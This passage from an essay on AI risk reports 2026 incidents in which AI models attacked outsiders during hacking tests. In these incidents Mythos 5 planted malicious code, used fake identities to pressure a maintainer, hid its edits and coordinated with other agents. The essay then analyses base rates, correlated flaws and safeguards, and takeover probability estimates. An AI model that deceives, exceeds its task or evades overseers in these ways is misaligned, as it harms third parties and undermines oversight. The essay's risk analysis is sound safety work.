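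The damage was limited. The public software library removed the malicious software within an hour, and Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies checking new software. The Opus 4.7 runs did more harm to ordinary people, because the model copied users' data and deleted an account. No run gave a model lasting power, and the models did not work together or try to hide what they had done.

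In its own assessment, Anthropic gives a moderate reading of the incidents, in which the models only pursued the tasks they were given, the incidents were severe cases of known problems, and current training methods can probably correct those problems. It also gives a pessimistic reading, in which nobody knows how to make extremely powerful models reliably aligned, and audits will become harder as models learn to recognize when they are being audited.

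A later experiment tests the claim that training is correcting the problem. Anthropic simulated a faulty hacking exercise that could be solved only by breaking the rules, and counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving someone. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%.

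This is a large improvement on Mythos 5, but not on the earlier Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which took severely harmful actions in 21% and 22% of runs. Mythos 5 looks unusually bad, and its successors seem to have returned to roughly the earlier level. In every harmful run, the newer models had correctly described the environment as simulated, so it isn't clear how they would have acted on the real internet.

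### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In late July, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately left internet access open to see what a model could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

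In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly objected to the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had created.

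The constraints had several flaws besides the open connection. AISI hadn't told the models to avoid contacting outsiders, because it hadn't thought models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the model to believe the challenge had no solution within the rules. This resembles the unsolvable tasks at OpenAI and Anthropic, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the model behaved the same way in other runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

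The editing also weakens one of the reassuring findings about Anthropic's incidents. Mythos 5 didn't try to hide its actions in Anthropic's test, but in AISI's test it tried to hide what it did from people. An overseer who had seen only Anthropic's test might have concluded that the model was reckless but open about its actions.

AISI caught the behavior three days after it began, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers. It stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. The software project was safe because its human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being careful.

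Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior". The term suggests a genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted, which is closer to a badly specified request than to a rebellion. AISI similarly explains that nobody told the model to deceive anyone, and that the deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task.

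AISI's observations also give pessimists reason for concern. It had never before seen a model act so independently and deceptively in the real world without specific prompting, and in August it couldn't say when the model had understood that its actions were real. Anthropic's first response was similarly cautious. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely.

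AISI said its early evidence on whether the model believed it was in a fictional test was mixed, and it planned an independent review with METR. Anthropic said it would also assess the transcripts.

Anthropic's replays of its own incident give some reason to doubt the most charitable reading, that Mythos 5 attacked people only because it thought they were fictional. Signs that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did. That fits Schneier's genie better, since a genie may know what the wisher would object to. If the same was true in AISI's test, the model could recognize a possible harm and still go ahead. But in Anthropic's replays the model changed course only when it was told directly that the system was real, and nobody told it that in AISI's test.

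### Why seven in 481 million is not a base rate

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched for others in roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking, such as records of ordinary training. An automatic first stage picked out 9.2 million with possible signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, which seems to support the moderates strongly.

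But most of those transcripts say nothing about what a model does when it has a flaw to exploit. The rate per transcript combines two probabilities:

P(attack) = P(flaw open) × P(attack | flaw open).

If only 14 of the 481 million runs combined an open connection with a task that the model couldn't finish by permitted means, seven attacks would be a rate of 50%. If 14,000 runs did, the rate would be 0.05%. The total number of transcripts is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which is closer to the truth.

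Using a narrower group of runs changes the result enormously:

| Attacks | Compared with | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 Anthropic runs | 481 million transcripts of all kinds | 1 in 69 million |
| 7 Anthropic runs | 9.2 million with possible signs of internet access | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 6 Anthropic runs | About 141,000 hacking tests in the first search, chosen because Claude might have gotten online | 1 in 24,000 |
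| 9 Mythos 5 runs at AISI | 43 runs by that model | 21% |
| About 700 OpenAI agents | About 1,200 that exchanged messages | 58% |

Even the third row is too broad, because a model that might have gotten online may never have tried, or may have finished its task without needing internet access. The count of attacks could also be too low. One of Anthropic's other Claude-based monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, so a search that relies on Claude's judgment may have missed similar cases.

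The last two rows come closer to the rate that the argument needs, but the agents' decisions weren't independent. Agents at AISI reused what earlier ones had left behind, and agents at OpenAI recruited one another. This makes 700 attackers much weaker evidence about the next agent than 700 separate experiments would be. AISI traces most of its 19 actions to one sustained effort by a single agent.

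Anthropic's simulated exercise avoids both problems, since every run contained the temptation and the runs were separate. But its 82% figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behavior. Anthropic doesn't know how often real work creates the same conditions.

The rate per transcript is still useful for judging how often Anthropic's combination of barriers, tasks and models failed in this way. If the company isolates its tests better, the rate will fall even if the models stay just as reckless. The rate also doesn't apply to a model that opens flaws for itself. Anthropic's models attacked outsiders after someone had left a connection open by mistake, so the number of attacks depended on how often people made that mistake. OpenAI's agents created their own opportunity, and for agents like those, P(flaw open) rises with the model's ability.

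## How to turn the steps into a probability

The attack rates in the 2026 tests ranged from one in 69 million to 58%, depending on which runs we count, but none of them is the probability of catastrophe. To estimate that, we have to assign a probability to each step of the argument and combine them. How we combine them can matter as much as their values.

### From modest doubt to near-certainty

Suppose training could leave a dangerous flaw in any of 50 places in an AI's goals, such as its attitude to honesty, to money or to being switched off. Each place has a 5% chance of being flawed. If the places are independent, the chance of at least one flaw is

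1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%.

With 100 places, the chance of at least one flaw is 99%. The arithmetic is correct, so someone who is 95% sure that each place has no flaw should be almost certain that the AI has one somewhere.

Now suppose the flaws share a cause. There is a 40% chance that the training method works well, in which case each place has only a 0.1% chance of a flaw. Otherwise the chance is 5%, as before. For 50 places, the chance of at least one flaw is now

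0.4 × 4.9% + 0.6 × 92.3% = 57%.

Part of this drop comes from the average chance per place falling from 5% to about 3%. But if we restore the average by making each flaw more likely when training goes badly, the total rises only to 61%. Adding places also raises the total slowly. At the original rates, 100 places give 63%, and it takes about 2,100 to reach 95%.

The argument depends on flaws in different places being independent, because then each additional place adds another chance of a flaw. If the flaws share a cause, the places tend to be sound or flawed together, so the overall probability of a flaw stays close to the chance that training went badly.

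A shared cause also makes inspections more informative. Suppose overseers check 20 of the 50 places, using a method that would reveal any flaw, and find none. If the places are independent, the chance of a flaw in the other 30 is still 79%, the same as before the inspection. If they share a cause, the clean result raises the chance that training worked well from 40% to 65%, and the chance of a flaw in the other 30 falls from 48% to 30%. A model that recognizes inspections and behaves well during them would remove this benefit.

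Full independence is implausible, because one training process shapes all of an AI's goals. Pessimists can accept this and argue that the shared cause is itself bad, because present methods would almost never work well on a superintelligence. If they put the chance of success at 2% instead of 40%, the total chance of failure across 100 places is again above 97%. But their low estimate is a claim about training methods, and counting the places where something might go wrong doesn't support it.

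### Why shared causes also weaken safeguards

Shared causes make disaster less likely when one flaw is enough to cause it, but more likely when several safeguards must fail at once, as in the earlier example of an AI's values and its deference. PTC's *Product Rule*, an entry in the software company's reliability manual, describes both effects for machines. When parts fail together, multiplying their separate probabilities underestimates the reliability of a machine that needs every part and overestimates the reliability of a machine with backup parts.

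*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven methods of aligning AI to see which conditions would defeat each. Three methods that are easy to use today, including training on human feedback, share almost all their weak points. For example, all three could fail if a model learned early to pretend to be aligned, or if judging an answer were about as hard as producing it. Two other methods, having AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge and directly changing a model's internal activity, complement each other better. The comparison is exploratory and relies more on judgment than experiment, but it gives little support for multiplying the failure rates of similar safeguards as if they were independent.

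It also gives little support to a pessimist who counts flaws as independent but dismisses the safeguards because they would all fail together. If one training process gives the safeguards a common weakness, it probably makes the flaws cluster too.

### Multiplying the four steps

Catastrophe requires all four premises of the argument from search to hold. The probability that they all hold is the probability of the first, multiplied by the probability of each later one *given* that the earlier ones hold. The table gives two sets of illustrative inputs, none of which anyone has measured. Throughout, "flaw" means only a gap that a strong optimizer could turn into a catastrophe.

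| Step | Moderate | Pessimist | Moderate's total with the pessimist's input here | Pessimist's total with the moderate's input here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous flaw remains | 60% | 99% | 5.9% | 49% |
| The AI finds and exploits it | 50% | 95% | 6.8% | 42% |
| Nobody repairs it first | 30% | 90% | 10.8% | 27% |
| The result is catastrophic | 40% | 95% | 8.6% | 34% |
| **All four** | **3.6%** | **80%** | | |

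The third input, repair, changes the result most in both directions. Because the inputs are multiplied, the effect of swapping one person's figure for another's depends on the ratio between them, and the pessimist's figure for repair is three times the moderate's. Another pair of people might differ most about something else, but repair is likely to be the main disagreement because the long-run risk depends heavily on whether it falls from one generation of models to the next.

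The first input matters least here, although the calculation with 50 places was about that input. Even if the moderate became certain that a flaw remained, the total would be only 6%.

The pessimist's inputs are all 90% or higher, but their product is still well short of near-certainty. The four inputs must average about 98.7% to reach 95%. A pessimist can defend figures that high by arguing that the last three steps also share a cause. An AI far more capable than people would be better at finding the flaw, preventing a repair and winning the conflict that follows. If such an AI has the wrong goal, 99% for each of the later steps might be reasonable. The main dispute would then be whether overseers can correct its goals before it becomes that capable.

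### Doubt about the argument itself

High inputs are only as reliable as the reasoning that produced them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of an event on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If *c* is the probability that it is sound, then

P(catastrophe) = *c* × P(catastrophe | sound) + (1 − *c*) × P(catastrophe | unsound).

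Ord and colleagues developed this for very small risks, such as the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Suppose a report puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the report is wrong, and one chance in 1,000 of the catastrophe if the report is wrong, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. They add that doubt about an argument also lowers extremely high estimates.

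Suppose the argument from search makes catastrophe certain if it is sound, and the risk is 20% if it isn't. For a total of 95%,

*c* + 0.2 × (1 − *c*) = 0.95,

so *c* must be about 94%. Someone who is 80% sure of the argument should put the risk at 84%, and someone who is 50% sure should put it at 60%. If the argument implies a risk of only 95% even when it is sound, there is no room for doubt at all.

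Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and they treat retractions as a lower limit on serious errors. A 6% allowance for error is above that range, but it may still be too low for the argument from search, which concerns machines that nobody has built and relies on several premises that specialists dispute.

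However, AI could still be dangerous even if the argument for doom is unsound. Someone who puts the risk at 60% for other reasons needs a *c* of only 88%. Moderates also have to allow for their own mistakes. If a moderate's reasoning implies a 1% risk, but the moderate is only 80% sure of that reasoning and would otherwise say 30%, the total risk is 6.8%.

### A published estimate of 2.6%

The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog published a calculation in stages in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Max Harms, the MIRI researcher, wrote a detailed reply and confirmed with the reviewer what each stage meant:

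| What has to happen | Chance, given the stages above |
|---|---|
| People build AIs that could decide to seize power | 90% |
| Ordinary training doesn't make them safe | 30% |
| Other methods don't make them safe either | 30% |
| No warning leads people to shut them down and ban them | 40% |
| The AIs are able to defeat humanity | 80% |
| **All five** | **2.6%** |

The reviewer still considers a 2.6% risk outrageous and wants the world to do much more about it. The reviewer objects only to the claim of near-certainty, since even a 90% chance at every stage would give a total probability of 59%.

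Harms replies that the reviewer counts some of the same evidence twice, in the second and third stages. The reviewer's hopes for the third stage include reinforcement learning and training in many environments, but by then these have supposedly already failed. Harms suggests merging the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success. This leaves the total at 2.6%, but shows how confident the reviewer is that somebody will align these AIs in time. Someone asked directly for that probability might say 70%, which would raise the total to 8.6%.

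The first stage also includes the possibility of a global ban. Harms points out that the book is about what happens *if* someone builds superintelligence, so a ban would not be evidence against its claim. Dropping that stage as well raises the total to 9.6%.

Harms adds that the list leaves out other routes to disaster. Someone could misuse an obedient AI, a risk the reviewer treats separately and rates at 8%. People could also lose control gradually as AIs outcompeted them, or a single rogue AI could hold humanity hostage even if nearly all the others were aligned.

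These are good reasons to think 2.6% is too low, but they don't bring the figure close to 95%. Harms doesn't offer a calculation of his own. He says his pessimism, like that of Yudkowsky and Soares, comes from years of looking for solutions and not finding them. He also thinks a non-expert reader who becomes as pessimistic as they are from the book alone is making a mistake.

### The multiple-stage fallacy and its opposite

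Harms's main complaint is that the review commits what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican presidential nominee. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. At 50% each, the last two stages would have left him a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets implied 75%.

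Yudkowsky thinks people go wrong in three ways. They don't update the later stages' probabilities enough after assuming the earlier stages have happened. They treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it, as Trump avoided a fight at the party convention by winning enough delegates beforehand. And they avoid assigning extreme probabilities, so a longer list of stages nearly always produces a lower final probability, and someone can make a conclusion look unlikely by adding stages.

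The first of these mistakes can be large even in a short calculation. Suppose someone gives the moderate and the pessimist in the earlier table a 50% chance each of being right. The average of their totals is 42%, but averaging their inputs row by row and then multiplying gives only 23%. The lower figure is wrong because it ignores the evidence each step would provide about which of them is right. If an AI has already exploited a dangerous flaw that nobody repaired, the pessimist was probably right, so the chance that the result is catastrophic should be about 90% instead of 68%, the average of their inputs for that step.

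Yudkowsky calls reasoning in stages "a doomed methodology" and concludes that nobody should do it. This goes too far, because multiplying conditional probabilities is a basic rule of probability, and without stages it is hard to see which claim two people disagree about. Harms accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful, but he also gives an example in which careless inputs produce too much pessimism. If someone guesses that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, the chance that it kills everyone within the century is 63%.

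The opposite error is to list many ways to fail and slightly overrate each one. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a short online post, observes that this method can make almost anything look likely. If 20 routes are mutually exclusive and each has a 1% chance, the total is 20%. Rating each at 4% raises the total to 80%, even though 4% still looks low.

Pessimists make a similar mistake when they dismiss each safeguard because it would probably fail. Suppose five safeguards each have only a 30% chance of preventing a disaster. If they are independent, all five fail 17% of the time. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that a shared weakness defeats all five, and that otherwise each works 60% of the time, independently of the others. Each still works 30% of the time overall, but all five now fail about 51% of the time. Even then, the five weak safeguards together roughly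 halve the risk.

### Grave danger without near-certainty

Paul Christiano, who had argued with Yudkowsky about whether training resembles an attack, is now among the most prominent people warning of an AI takeover. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AIs pursuing goals would make the decisions people make today, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person facing the US military. He thought many people would probably die.

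Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow it down, but thought the risk would remain very high even then. A week later, in an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three at the current pace.

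These figures are judgments, and they have changed quickly. In September, Christiano had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three (Dellinger, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away*). He acknowledged that these estimates didn't come from a precise model.

None of Christiano's estimates is near 95%, but he is asking for drastic action. When he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, he said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Speaking as a private citizen in the interview, he called on AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft. He expects this to take at least several months, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).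 A 10% risk of takeover within a year is a strong reason to accept such a delay if it would remove even a modest part of the risk.

### Common mistakes

Many disagreements about the probability of doom arise partly because people are answering different questions. The estimates below cover different things, so they are less comparable than they look.

| Who | What would happen | When | Estimate |
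|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of human control | Within three years | 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if development goes as fast as possible | Within three years | About 50% |
| Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, fall 2026 | Misaligned AI makes normal life impossible, for example through death or a major war | Within one year | Perhaps 20% |
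| Bentham's Bulldog | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | At any time | 2.6% |

Shlegeris's figure includes wars that humanity might survive, so it can't be compared directly with the others. Christiano's two figures differ partly because the second assumes that nobody slows down. The first things to check in any estimate are therefore which event it covers, over what period, and under what conditions.

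Other mistakes are easier to spot in the steps of a calculation:

| Mistake | Sign of it |
|---|---|
| Treating a flaw as a catastrophe | The only number is the chance that something is wrong with the AI |
| Changing the meaning of "flaw" | Trivial gaps count in the first step, but only deadly ones in the last |
| Counting evidence twice | One piece of news, such as a better training method, would be the main reason to change two steps |
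| Choosing convenient correlations | Flaws are independent but safeguards fail together, or the reverse |
| False precision | The total has more digits than anyone could defend in the inputs |

It also helps to estimate the chance of survival separately. Suppose the moderate, having put catastrophe at 3.6%, lists ten things that have to go right for humanity to survive, such as good security at AI companies and competent governments, and gives each a 70% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all ten go right is 2.8%. The chances of catastrophe and survival should add up to 100%, but these add up to about 6%. The first estimate is based on the assumption that people survive if any one of four steps fails, and the second on the assumption that they survive only if all ten things go right. To find the error, the moderate should ask whether each of the ten failures would be fatal on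 its own, and whether an AI blocked at one of the four steps could find another way to take over.
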